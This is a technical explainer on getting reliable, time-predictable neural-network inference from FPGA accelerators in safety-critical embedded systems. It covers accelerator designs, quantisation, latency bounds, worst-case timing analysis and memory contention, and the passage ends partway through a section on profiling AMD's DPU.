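# Reliable and time-predictable neural-network inference on FPGAs in safety-critical embedded systems

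## FPGA inference and what safety-critical use asks of it

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring depend on configuration data that its user loads after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs to run trained neural networks in cars, robots and spacecraft, where a computer has to turn sensor data into a decision within a fixed time and on a few watts. In some of these systems, a late or wrong result can injure someone. Hardware for such safety-critical uses must deliver every result before a known deadline, and no hardware fault may cause a dangerous output undetected. These two requirements conflict because checking for faults and repairing them takes time and chip area that the network also needs.

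### What the network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the computation of one output as

$$y_j = f\left(\sum_i W_{ij}\, x_i + b\right)$$

The inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$ are the activations, the $W_{ij}$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training finds the weights. Inference runs the network with those weights on new data, and embedded devices usually do only inference.

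Inference consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs about two million operations. Many networks perform the same operations on every image, so an empty street requires as many multiplications as a crowded one. Predictable timing depends on this property, which some networks lack. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) timed several networks that map the space around a car from camera images. One adapts its computation to the scene, and the standard deviation of its latency was 27.5% of the mean. Another also skips empty space but always makes the same number of queries, and its standard deviation was 1.1% of the mean.

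Weights usually leave training as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Before a network goes onto an FPGA, a tool typically converts weights and activations to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation. For AMD's accelerator the tool divides each value $a$ by a power of two, rounds it and cuts it off at the ends of the 8-bit range:

$$q(a) = \operatorname{sat}_{[-128,\,127]}\left(\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{a}{2^k}\right)\right)$$

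Aksoy, Bekman and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantization Effects of Artificial Neural Networks for Embedded Edge-Computing Applications* that quantisation cut the memory use of their image networks about four-fold. Quantisation also introduces rounding error, which a few extreme values can make severe. In one layer of the network that Que and colleagues deployed, the largest activation was 206.6, while 99.9% of activations were below 6.0. A scale wide enough for the largest value left only about five distinct levels for most of the others. Clipping activations above 32 before quantisation solved most of the problem.

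### What an FPGA contains

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that can implement any logic function of its inputs by storing the output for every input combination. A flip-flop next to it holds one bit and takes a new value in step with the clock. Programmable wiring connects up to millions of these pairs into larger circuits.

Multiplying with lookup tables is inefficient, so manufacturers add dedicated arithmetic blocks. *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019) describes the blocks in AMD's UltraScale+ family, each of which can compute $w \cdot i + b$ on numbers of up to 18, 27 and 48 bits. This operation is almost exactly the inner step of a neural network. Block memory, in units of 36 kibibits, stores weights and activations close to the arithmetic blocks.

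Configuration memory defines all of this circuitry. Its cells hold the contents of the lookup tables and the setting of every switch in the wiring. In most large FPGAs, they are ordinary static memory cells, which a stray particle can flip. While a flipped bit in an activation corrupts one number in one frame, a flipped configuration bit can rewire the circuit or change its logic. Antunes and Podobas (2026) point out in *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* that this change persists until something rewrites the configuration.

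### One frame from camera to result

Embedded designs often use an FPGA SoC, a single chip that combines ordinary processors with FPGA fabric. Much of the published work on predictable inference uses AMD's Zynq UltraScale+. *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs* takes the ZCU102 board as its reference. The Zynq chip on that board has application processors at 1.1 GHz, which run Linux, and simpler real-time processors at 600 MHz. The processors and fabric communicate over AXI, the standard on-chip bus. One set of AXI ports lets software control circuits in the fabric, and another lets those circuits reach the external memory (DRAM) that they share with the processors.

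Consider an object detector that watches the road through one camera at 30 frames per second on such a device. A new frame arrives every 33.3 ms, and the detector has to finish each frame before the next one comes. It runs on the Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), a closed-source AMD accelerator that sits in the fabric and executes compiled networks as instructions. At start-up, software loads the instructions and weights into DRAM. After that, each frame goes through the same steps:

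1. The camera sends raw data with one colour value per pixel. The system reassembles the packets, corrects brightness and white balance, and reconstructs a full-colour image.
2. Software resizes the image to what the network expects, converts it to 8-bit numbers and places it in a DRAM buffer.
3. Software writes to the DPU's control registers to start it, then goes to sleep.
4. The DPU fetches instructions, weights and image from DRAM through its own AXI ports. It writes intermediate results back to DRAM, reads them again for later layers, and finally writes the output.
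5. The DPU raises an interrupt. The operating system wakes the software, which turns the raw output into labelled boxes and hands them to whatever controls the vehicle.

Only the fourth step is inference. In *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoC Platforms*, Restuccia and Biondi measured about 8 ms for this step with a YOLOv3 detector on a ZCU102, which would leave about 25 ms of the budget for the other steps. Those steps can easily take longer than inference. In *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* (2025), a driving-vision system that needed roughly 40 ms of DPU time per frame reached only 10.54 frames per second because preparing the images took longer than analysing them.

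A system that works on several frames at once, each at a different step, can have a throughput of 30 frames per second even if its latency, the time it takes to process each frame, is 100 ms. A braking function depends on latency, and a rate of 30 frames per second does not by itself imply an answer within 33.3 ms.

### Why an average is not a bound

Frame $k$ arrives at time $r_k$ and its result is ready at $f_k$, so its response time is $R_k = f_k - r_k$. The system meets a deadline $D$ if $R_k \le D$ for every frame. Jitter is the spread of the response times. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) define it as the largest response time minus the smallest.

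Worst-case execution time is the longest a job can take when it never has to wait for its processor or accelerator core. The deadline applies to the worst-case response time, which is the longest time from request to result, including waiting and interference from other work. If the detector needs 8 ms on the DPU but arrives just after another network has started a 7 ms job there, its execution time is still 8 ms, but its response time is 15 ms.

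An invented test of 1,000 frames shows how little the usual statistics reveal about either worst case:

| Response time | Number of frames |
|---|---|
| 20 ms | 995 |
| 25 ms | 4 |
| 60 ms | 1 |

The average is 20.06 ms, the 99th percentile is 20 ms and the 99.9th percentile is 25 ms, all below the 33.3 ms deadline, but one of the thousand frames took 60 ms. At 30 frames per second the camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a system that missed deadlines at this rate would be late 108 times an hour. The 60 ms maximum isn't an upper bound either, since one of the next thousand frames might take 80 ms.

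Even when most inferences finish close to the average time, a few can take much longer. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), 500 inferences with NVIDIA's TensorRT software had a mean latency of 1.228 ms, a 99th percentile of 1.276 ms and a maximum of 3.924 ms. Que and colleagues ran a fixed load of six inferences per frame on a small FPGA board with a 100 ms deadline. In three runs of 100,000 frames each, between 0.027% and 0.152% of frames were late. If misses are independent, a 1,000-frame test at the lower rate has about a three-in-four chance of containing no late frames.

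Benchmarks have to use percentiles instead of bounds. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) chose the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks in *MLPerf Automotive* because higher percentiles need more samples, and they wanted a run to take about a day rather than weeks. That choice is sensible for comparing products, but the invented system above would pass. A bound needs an argument that covers every possible execution, including those nobody has measured.

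### Late answers, wrong answers and wrong judgements

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a flipped configuration bit in an adder. An error is the incorrect internal state that results, here a wrong sum. A failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service, for example by omitting a pedestrian from its list of detected objects. Many faults never cause a failure, because the affected circuit may be idle or the wrong sum may be too small to change which label scores highest.

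By this definition, a late answer is a failure even if it is correct. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car's braking command, which can be useless or dangerous if it comes too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 46 cm in 33.3 ms and 1.4 m in 100 ms.

Some failures are also easier for the rest of the system to detect than others. When an accelerator crashes or hangs, service stops, and a watchdog (an independent timer) can detect this. Biondi and colleagues propose then handing control to a simpler, well-tested controller. The watchdog in FALCON instead republishes the previous map of the surroundings, shifted by the car's own motion and marked as stale. With it, all 300,000 frames in three test runs produced some output within 110.2 ms, against a deadline of 100 ms. But a pedestrian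 who first appears during the missed frame is absent from the old map. A watchdog also cannot detect silent data corruption, where a wrong answer arrives on time and looks plausible. Detecting that requires some check on the computation itself.

A network can also misjudge a scene without any hardware fault or delay. FALCON's board recognised only 14.8% of the space that pedestrians occupied and 5.7% of the space that bicycles occupied, which Que and colleagues call far below what a braking function needs. Slight blur, with a spread of one pixel, cut the overall accuracy score from 28.9 to 13.8 without changing the amount of computation, so a timing analysis would give the same result for sharp and blurred images. Voting among three identical copies of the network would not catch such errors, because all three would miss the same pedestrian. Biondi and colleagues suggest using different networks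 trained on different data, which may catch some of these mistakes. Because different networks can still fail on the same inputs, they also want the simpler controller as a backup.

### Why designers choose FPGAs over GPUs

Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are often the better choice for large or frequently changing models with many cameras. The main argument for FPGAs in safety-critical systems is their predictable timing. Restuccia and Biondi argue that FPGA accelerators behave very regularly from one clock cycle to the next, whereas common commercial GPUs schedule work by internal rules that their makers don't publish.

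The most direct measurements come from Que and colleagues, who ran the same small network 100,000 times on each platform and divided the slowest run time by the median. The ratio was at most 1.5 on the FPGA board, up to 4.4 on NVIDIA's embedded Jetson Orin and 23.6 on the worst datacentre GPU. The comparison favours the FPGA because it had the board to itself, while the datacentre GPUs were in shared cluster nodes and computed at a different precision. Orin's ratio also fell as low as 1.1 in some runs.

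Much of a GPU's jitter comes from the processor that feeds it. Sinha and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, loaded a host computer with background tasks and measured a jitter of 97.99 ms for one network with a median latency of 0.83 ms. When they moved the control loop onto the GPU, jitter stayed below 0.1 ms for all five networks they tested. FPGA boards also have host processors, and on the FALCON board heavy processor load raised the slowest-to-median latency ratio from 1.045 to 1.78. Reserving a core for the inference software lowered it to 1.077.

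The stronger argument for FPGAs is probably that engineers can see and control what happens on the bus. Although the DPU is closed-source, Restuccia and Biondi placed a monitoring circuit beside it in the fabric and recorded every memory transfer, cycle by cycle. They could then base a worst-case analysis on these records. A commercial GPU has no comparable place to add a monitoring circuit.

FPGAs also use little power, though the saving depends on the hardware they are compared with. The FALCON board drew 5.8 to 6.6 W during inference, against 7.4 W for Orin in its 15 W mode and 329 W for a busy workstation GPU. The FPGA is clearly slower, however. The complete mapping network took about 1.3 seconds per frame on the board and 33.5 ms on a datacentre GPU.

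An FPGA's flexibility depends on configuration memory, which radiation can corrupt. Antunes and Podobas note that this memory makes up most of the state in a typical FPGA and is the main source of its failures under radiation. A single upset there can subtly alter the detector's circuit, and at 30 frames per second the altered circuit would process 1,800 frames a minute until something repaired it.

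## How the accelerator's design sets its latency and its use of the chip

Even a large FPGA has only a few thousand arithmetic blocks, while a network may need billions of multiplications per image. An accelerator therefore has to use each block many times. The designer chooses the order of the multiplications and where the chip stores the weights. These choices determine how many clock cycles an inference takes and whether every image takes the same number.

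One convolutional layer is enough to show the arithmetic. Each output pixel of such a layer depends on a small window of input pixels, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. Each pixel inside a network has many values, called channels. A layer with 3×3 windows, a 56×56 image, 64 input channels and 64 output channels needs

$$56 \cdot 56 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 64 \cdot 64 \approx 115.6 \text{ million}$$

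multiply-adds. An accelerator that performs 2,048 of them per cycle needs at least 56,448 cycles, or 0.19 ms at 300 MHz. The same minimum applies to every design with 2,048 multipliers, but some designs come much closer to it than others.

### Dataflow accelerators

A dataflow accelerator has a separate circuit for each layer, and data stream from one layer to the next. Two open-source tools, FINN and hls4ml, generate such circuits from trained networks. In FINN, a layer has $P$ processing elements that each perform $S$ multiplications per cycle. If the layer has $X$ output channels that each depend on $Y$ inputs, and $N$ output pixels, the hardware has to repeat its work

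$$F = \frac{Y}{S} \cdot \frac{X}{P} \cdot N$$

times per image, according to *Scaling Binarized Neural Networks on Reconfigurable Logic* (2017). This reuse is called folding. In the example layer, $Y = 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 64 = 576$, $X = 64$ and $N = 3{,}136$. With $P = 64$ and $S = 32$, the layer takes $18 \cdot 1 \cdot 3{,}136 = 56{,}448$ cycles.

$F$ is also the layer's initiation interval, the number of cycles between the starts of consecutive images. All layers run at the same time, so a layer with too little hardware for its workload limits the throughput of the whole pipeline (*To Spike or Not to Spike*, 2023). If the example layer is the slowest, the pipeline processes about 5,300 images per second at 300 MHz. Extra multipliers in any other layer would be wasted, so FINN users adjust $P$ and $S$ until all layers take about the same time.

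The latency of one image is roughly the slowest layer's interval plus the fill time, which is how long the first data take to reach the end of the pipeline. The fill time is short because a layer can start before it has a complete image. A second 3×3 layer behind the example layer needs one row of 56 pixels and two pixels of the next row before it can start. A pixel arrives every 18 cycles, so the second layer starts after about 1,000 cycles. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) reports a small network for reading house numbers that accepts a new image every 1,029 cycles and finishes it after 1,045. The images have 1,024 pixels, so the design takes in about one pixel per cycle and needs very little time to fill.

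In hls4ml, the user controls folding with a reuse factor $R$. A layer with an $M \times N$ weight matrix performs at most $MN/R$ multiplications per cycle. *N-TORC* (2025) states that $R$ must divide $MN$ evenly. The Latency strategy in hls4ml builds the weights into the multiplier circuits, and the compiler can delete every multiplication by zero. The Resource strategy keeps the weights in block memory and reads a new slice each cycle, so one matrix multiplication has an interval of $R$ cycles. This strategy suits larger layers, though moving the weights usually adds latency.

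Synthesis, the step that turns the design into a circuit, fixes nearly all of the timing. Weights stay on the chip, so inference never waits to load them from DRAM. The non-linear functions also take constant time. *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023) describes how FINN replaces them with comparisons against stored thresholds, while hls4ml reads the more complicated ones from precomputed tables.

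The remaining variation in latency comes mainly from the two ends of the pipeline, where images arrive and results leave. Buffers between layers absorb short pauses. For AMD chips, hls4ml can simulate the design, record the largest number of items each buffer holds, and set the buffer's depth to one more than that. If the receiver of the results pauses for longer than it did in the simulation, a buffer can fill and stall the layers before it.

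The drawback is that the entire network has to fit on the chip. Schulte and colleagues warn that very large or complex models can fail to compile. But useful driving networks can fit, and they cite one that labels every pixel of a road scene in about 5 ms using less than 30% of a ZCU102's resources.

### Systolic arrays

A systolic array is a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours every clock cycle. The same grid computes all layers in turn. In a common arrangement, each unit holds one weight while activations move across the grid and partial sums move down it. Layers have far more weights than the grid has units, so a compiler cuts each layer's weight matrix into tiles, which the array processes one after another.

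Suppose that the grid has 32 rows and 64 columns, which again makes 2,048 multipliers. The example layer's 576×64 weight matrix fills exactly 18 tiles, and 3,136 pixels have to pass through each one. Data need another $32 + 64 - 2 = 94$ cycles to cross the grid, so the total is

$$18 \cdot (3{,}136 + 94) = 58{,}140 \text{ cycles},$$

or 3% above the minimum. The overhead is much worse for small images. With a 7×7 image, only 49 pixels pass through each tile, and the array would spend about two thirds of its time filling and emptying unless it could start the next tile early.

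Synthesis fixes the size of the grid and compilation fixes the order of the tiles, so the cycle count within a tile is constant. The weights usually sit in DRAM, and the accelerator copies them to on-chip buffers when it needs them, so the wait for the next tile's data may vary.

*Bit-Width-Aware Design Environment for Few-Shot Learning on Edge AI Hardware* (2026) compares a systolic array from the Tensil toolchain with a FINN pipeline, both on a small PYNQ-Z1 board. An image classifier took 35.9 ms on the systolic array and 16.3 ms on the pipeline. The paper attributes the gap to Tensil's DRAM transfers, which FINN avoids by keeping the weights in block memory. FINN used fewer arithmetic blocks but more lookup tables, flip-flops and block memory.

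### Instruction-driven processors

The DPU also reuses one set of multipliers for all layers, but it executes instructions from AMD's compiler. An engineer can change the network by loading different instructions and weights, without changing the circuit.

AMD's *Architecture of the DPUCZDX8G* lists eight sizes of the DPU for Zynq UltraScale+. The largest, B4096, works on 8 pixels, 16 input channels and 16 output channels at once. That makes 2,048 multiply-adds per cycle, which AMD counts as 4,096 operations. For a DPU that handles $p$ pixels, $i$ input channels and $o$ output channels per cycle, a simple estimate for a $k \times k$ convolution on an image of height $H$ and width $W$ is

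$$\text{cycles} = k^2 \cdot H \cdot \left\lceil \frac{W}{p} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{C_{\text{in}}}{i} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{C_{\text{out}}}{o} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, because a partly filled tile takes as long as a full one. For the example layer this gives:

| DPU size | Pixels × inputs × outputs | Cycles | Time at 300 MHz | Multipliers in use |
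|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1024 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 225,792 | 0.75 ms | 100% |
| B1600 | 8 × 10 × 10 | 172,872 | 0.58 ms | 84% |
| B2304 | 8 × 12 × 12 | 127,008 | 0.42 ms | 79% |
| B3136 | 8 × 14 × 14 | 88,200 | 0.29 ms | 84% |
| B4096 | 8 × 16 × 16 | 56,448 | 0.19 ms | 100% |

The example layer fits B4096 exactly because 64 is a multiple of 16. With 65 input channels, the layer would take 25% longer to do 1.6% more work. A layer that reads a colour image has three input channels, so 13 of the 16 input lanes would be idle unless the compiler rearranged the data.

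Real layers take longer than these figures mostly because moving data to the multipliers takes time. At one byte per value, the example layer reads 201 kB of activations and 37 kB of weights and writes 201 kB of results. If all of this passes through DRAM, the memory has to transfer 2.3 GB/s to keep up with B4096. At best, the DPU transfers data for one tile while it computes another, and the layer takes as long as the slower of the two. If transfer and computation cannot overlap, the layer takes the sum of their times.

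Memory bandwidth limits fully connected layers most. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs about 4,000 cycles of computation on the B4096, or 13 µs, even with seven of the eight pixel lanes idle. But the layer uses each of its million weights only once per image, and fetching them takes 250 µs at an assumed 4 GB/s, so faster multipliers would make almost no difference. Reading instructions and starting each operation add further cycles.

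The compiler fixes the instructions and their order, so the DPU does the same work for every image. Its memory transfer times can still vary, especially when processors or other accelerators use the same DRAM.

### Saving chip area

Folding is the most direct way to save area. Halving $P$ in FINN halves the number of multipliers in a layer and doubles its cycle count, but the new count is also constant. *Design Rules for Extreme-Edge Scientific Computing on AI Engines* (2026) describes the same trade-off in hls4ml. While the chip has room, larger layers use more area and the interval stays nearly constant. Once resources run short, layers have to share multipliers and the interval grows.

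Folding does not always save area, though. With hls4ml's Latency strategy, a higher reuse factor reduces resource use if the multipliers are dedicated arithmetic blocks. Schulte and colleagues warn that if the compiler has built the multipliers from lookup tables, resource use may stay the same or rise, while the interval still gets longer.

Lower-precision numbers need smaller multipliers. hls4ml works with QKeras, a library for training networks at low precision, and with HGQ, which can learn a separate bit width for every weight. The table shows results from Schulte and colleagues for the house-number network and for a much smaller one that classifies particle collisions. "Shift-and-add" designs contain no multipliers.

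| Network and version | Accuracy | Arithmetic blocks | Lookup tables | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, QKeras | 94% | 174 | 111,000 | 1,035 cycles |
| House numbers, HGQ | 93.9% | 58 | 69,000 | 1,050 cycles |
| House numbers, HGQ with fewer bits | 91.9% | 15 | 40,000 | 1,058 cycles |
| The same, shift-and-add | 91.9% | 0 | 31,000 | 1,045 cycles |
| Collisions, shift-and-add | 76.9% | 0 | 11,978 | 5 cycles |
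| Collisions, shift-and-add with fewer bits | 75.9% | 0 | 2,891 | 3 cycles |

Using fewer bits greatly reduced the area of the house-number network but not its latency, because the pixels still arrive one per cycle. Switching from QKeras to HGQ barely reduced accuracy, but the next step lowered it by two percentage points. The collision network takes in all its inputs at once, so simpler arithmetic shortened its path. A safety engineer could use the saved area for protection against faults, though the number format also affects how much damage a flipped bit can do.

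A faster clock can increase latency. The more accurate collision network took 23.4 ns with a 5 ns clock period (200 MHz). When Schulte and colleagues aimed for 1 GHz, the compiler inserted extra registers. The network then reached 713 MHz and accepted new inputs more often, but it needed 28 cycles, or 39.3 ns, to produce each result.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the result. Removing scattered weights saves little in a folded design, because the shared multiplier still has to process the others. One method that Schulte and colleagues describe therefore removes all the weights that one arithmetic block processes, so that the block can be removed too. It reduced the number of arithmetic blocks by a factor of 2.2 to 12.2 and block memory by a factor of 1.4 to 5.2, with minimal loss of accuracy. This kind of pruning keeps timing constant, because the set of removed weights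 is fixed before the tool builds the circuit.

### When timing depends on the image

Early exits save time by stopping before the last layer. A small classifier partway through the network produces a provisional answer, and inference ends there if the answer looks reliable enough. This check used to be slow on FPGAs. *ExitLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and Constantinides, 2026) replaced a 180-cycle confidence calculation with a small network of lookup tables that takes 12 cycles. With the saved area put back into use, throughput on handwritten digits was 2.2 to 4.1 times that of designs without exits, depending on the area available.

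Early exits improve average speed. In another experiment, Cassidy and colleagues added them to a six-stage network whose neurons are lookup tables. Its mean latency fell from 6.55 to 2.27 ns, and its accuracy fell by 0.3 points. A digit that triggers no exit still passes through all six stages, so a deadline analysis has to use the full latency of about 6.5 ns.

Early exits can also create new delays. For the throughput designs, the tool sized the second half of the pipeline to handle 25% of images continuing past the exit. About 16% continued in the test. If fog made every camera image too difficult to exit early, the second half would receive four times the traffic it was sized for, and images would queue. A designer who needs a latency bound has to size the second half for all images, which gives up much of the area saving.

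Skipping zero activations raises a similar problem. Many activations are zero because layers often replace negative values with zero, but which ones are zero depends on the image. An accelerator that skips them is therefore faster on some images than on others, and a safe latency bound must assume it skips none unless someone can prove a minimum. Skipping zero weights doesn't cause this problem because the weights are the same for every image.

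Latency can also vary because of software that runs after the network has finished. An object detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one pedestrian. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. With $n$ boxes it may need $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. An image of a crowded street can therefore take longer to process than one of an empty street, even if the DPU spends the same time on both. A fixed limit on the number of boxes bounds the filtering time, but in a very crowded scene it could discard a low-scoring box that marks a real pedestrian.

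### Processors built for predictable timing

Some researchers run networks on processors whose worst-case execution time a tool can calculate. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, translated networks into simple C code with fixed loops and compiled it for Patmos, a processor designed for such analysis. Their main example steers a model racing car and must respond every 100 ms. With fixed-point numbers at 50 MHz, the tool calculated a worst-case execution time of 82.83 ms, which is within that limit. The bound with floating-point numbers was 3,235 ms, far above the limit, partly because the duration of floating-point operations is hard to predict.

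Pearce and colleagues also ran the same network a million times on a Raspberry Pi. Their code averaged 0.98 ms and never took more than 1.401 ms. Google's TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average, at 0.096 ms, but its slowest run took 2.269 ms.

A single Patmos core is too slow for most vision networks. The bound above is about 170 cycles per connection in a network with only 24,320 connections. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines up to 16 vector cores, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Each vector core can access only its own small memories. A separate management core moves all data between these memories and DRAM, so the vector cores never compete for memory access.

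To plan these movements, an earlier paper, *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024), proposes splitting the network into subtasks and calculating a worst-case time for each one. The compiler then fixes when each subtask starts and when each transfer takes place, with only one transfer at a time. The plan works only if data flows the same way for every input. Networks that adapt to the image, or hardware that skips zeros, would need extra assumptions. DRAM access times still vary, so the schedule has to reserve the worst-case time for every transfer.

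The evidence for MultiVic is limited so far. Kirschner and colleagues multiplied two 1,024×1,024 matrices 100 times on each configuration and found very little variation. The eight-core version performed best, with a median of 728,548,804 cycles. They convert this to 4.33 seconds at its maximum clock of 168 MHz, but they ran the test at 100 MHz, and raising the core clock would not speed up the DRAM. They started each computation when the previous one ended instead of following a timed schedule, and they left the compiler for whole networks to future work.

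MultiVic is also very slow. With eight cores, it achieved about 1.5 multiply-adds per cycle, while the largest DPU peaks at 2,048. At MultiVic's rate, the example convolution would take nearly half a second. A dataflow accelerator seems the better choice when the network fits on the chip and rarely changes, because it has constant timing without this loss of speed. However, MultiVic can run other networks without a new circuit.

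### What AMD ships now

Most of the published timing work on commercial FPGA accelerators concerns the DPU for Zynq UltraScale+, now an old product. AMD's *IP and Tool Version Compatibility* shows that this DPU stayed at version 4.1 from release 3.0 through release 5.0 of the Vitis AI toolchain. AMD's *Release Notes 5.0* say that the company updated the DPU to work with its 2025.1 design tools, but release 5.0 omits the Vitis AI Library, so users who need it have to go back to earlier versions. A second compatibility page, also titled *IP and Tool Version Compatibility*, already marks the DPU as "not updated" in release 3.5. AMD calls such products mature, provides no matching ready-made board image or reference design for them, and tests them extensively only for major releases.

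Newer versions of the toolchain target different chips. AMD's *Vitis AI 6.1* lists the DPU architecture as deprecated and replaces it with a Neural Processing Unit (NPU) for the Versal AI Edge series. AMD's *Release Notes* for version 6.3 cover the second generation of that series and the 2026.1 design tools. Like the DPU, the NPU executes instructions and can switch networks without a new circuit. But part of it runs on AI Engines, hardwired vector processors that Zynq UltraScale+ chips lack, so the NPU cannot run on existing Zynq boards.

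Operations that the NPU does not support run on the ordinary processors, where the operating system can delay them. A timing analysis of the DPU does not apply to the NPU, because their instruction sets, compute hardware and memory transfer patterns all differ.

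## Bounding the latency of one network that reads from shared memory

The DPU does the same work for every image, so most of the variation in its latency comes from the DRAM it shares with the processors. A latency bound has to cover the slowest possible memory accesses, and every method of finding such a bound depends on assumptions about the hardware.

### The observed maximum and the bound

Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, distinguish between the longest time in a test, the true worst-case execution time and an upper bound that comes from analysis:

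$$T_{\text{observed}} \le T_{\text{worst}} \le T_{\text{bound}}$$

The true worst case is usually unknown, because a program can have too many combinations of inputs and hardware states to test them all. Tests approach it from below, and analysis from above. A bound is safe if it is at least as large as the true worst case, and tight if it is only slightly larger. A bound of ten seconds for the object detector would probably be safe but useless at 30 frames per second.

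If a bound is twice the longest measurement, these two numbers alone don't show how much of the gap comes from excessive caution in the analysis and how much comes from slow cases that the test missed.

### Static analysis

Static analysis derives a bound without running the program. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) describes three steps. A tool first works out which paths through the program are possible and how many times each loop can repeat. It then uses a hardware model to find an upper limit on the time each piece of code can take. Finally, it searches for the slowest possible path. A tool of this kind produced the bound of 82.83 ms for the model racing car on the Patmos processor.

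The first step is hard for ordinary software but easy for most compiled networks, which have fixed loops and no branches that depend on the image. The second step is harder for these networks because it requires an accurate model of the processor and its memory. Even with such a model, adding up the worst-case time of each instruction doesn't always give a safe bound. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts the outcome of a branch and fetches instructions in advance. If the prediction is wrong, these instructions displace useful ones from the cache. A cache miss just before the branch can prevent the wrong prediction, so the program can finish sooner after a miss than after a hit. Researchers call such effects timing anomalies.

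Kirschner and colleagues built MultiVic from a processor core and a vector unit that are free of timing anomalies, so engineers can bound each part separately and combine the results. They still have to assume a worst case only for the DRAM. By contrast, Aromolo and colleagues note that AMD provides neither a simulator nor a static timing tool for the DPU, so outsiders can only characterise it by measurement.

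### Measurement under deliberate stress

According to Wilhelm and colleagues, most of industry runs the program many times and takes the longest observed time as its estimate, which generally underestimates the worst case. Engineers often add a margin, for example 20%, but Davis and Cucu-Grosjean point out that nothing guarantees the margin is large enough. In the earlier invented test of 1,000 frames, one frame took 60 ms and the rest took at most 25 ms. If the test had ended before the 60 ms frame, a 20% margin would have given an estimate of 30 ms, half the time that frame took.

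A better test deliberately creates the worst conditions. To time a network on one DPU core, Aromolo and colleagues replaced the other cores with circuits that flood the memory controller with requests, and ran 10,000 inferences of each network. The longest measured time is a safe estimate only if this traffic delays the network at least as much as anything that will happen in operation.

Engineers can easily choose a stress test that underestimates the worst-case slowdown. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) reports a 1.3-fold slowdown on the ZCU102 board when one memory benchmark served as both the program under test and the source of interference. The real worst case on the same board, which combined several effects, was a 12-fold slowdown.

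### Probabilistic estimates

Probabilistic methods replace the single bound with a curve that gives, for each time $x$, an upper limit on the probability that a run takes longer than $x$. At 30 frames per second, allowing one late frame per billion hours corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-14}$ per frame. Engineers cannot practically test for long enough to observe such a rare event, so they extrapolate from more common ones.

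Most of them use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. In one version, the engineer divides the measured times into blocks, keeps the maximum of each block, fits a curve from a standard family to these maxima, and uses the curve to estimate the rare cases. The theory requires runs that are independent, or at least stationary, meaning their statistics don't change over time. When the runs depend on each other or the curve fits badly, *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) treats its extrapolated values as diagnostic outputs, not timing estimates.

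The measured runs must also represent future operation. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call this a key open problem, and it is hardest for off-the-shelf hardware whose timing depends on its history. A million runs on an idle system are poor evidence of latency on a busy one. Slow runs may also cluster, so a low probability that any one frame is late doesn't rule out several late frames in a row.

Extreme value theory has a further difficulty. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, point out that the engineer has to choose where the tail of the distribution begins, and that no definitive rule exists for this choice. They use inequalities instead. For an execution time $X$, a limit $b$ and any positive $k$,

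$$P(X \ge b) \le \frac{E(X^k)}{b^k}$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The formula works for any distribution, but a few very slow runs make it pessimistic. For the invented test of 1,000 frames, the best whole-number choice is $k = 6$. The formula then limits the probability of exceeding 33.3 ms to about 8%, although only 0.1% of the frames did.

Toba and colleagues saw a milder version of this in timing data from Autoware, software for self-driving vehicles. For the function that estimates the vehicle's acceleration, the limit at a probability of one in a thousand was about twice the longest observed time. They got tighter limits by replacing $x^k$ with functions that level off for large $x$, such as powers of the arctangent. But the average in the formula still comes from a sample, so their method also depends on representative measurements.

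### How the DPU uses memory

At the IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium in 2021, Restuccia and Biondi presented what was, as far as they knew, the first work on time-predictable neural networks on FPGAs. Their method falls between measurement and static analysis. They measured how the DPU uses the bus and then calculated the longest delay that this use could cause.

They ran a single DPU at 330 MHz on a ZCU102 board with AMD's standard software. Their profiling circuit ran in parallel with the DPU's existing connections, so it did not slow any transfers. They profiled six driver-assistance networks: one for finding lanes, one for finding licence plates, one for reading the plates, two for detecting objects and one for detecting pedestrians. Each network ran 1,000 times on randomly chosen street images.

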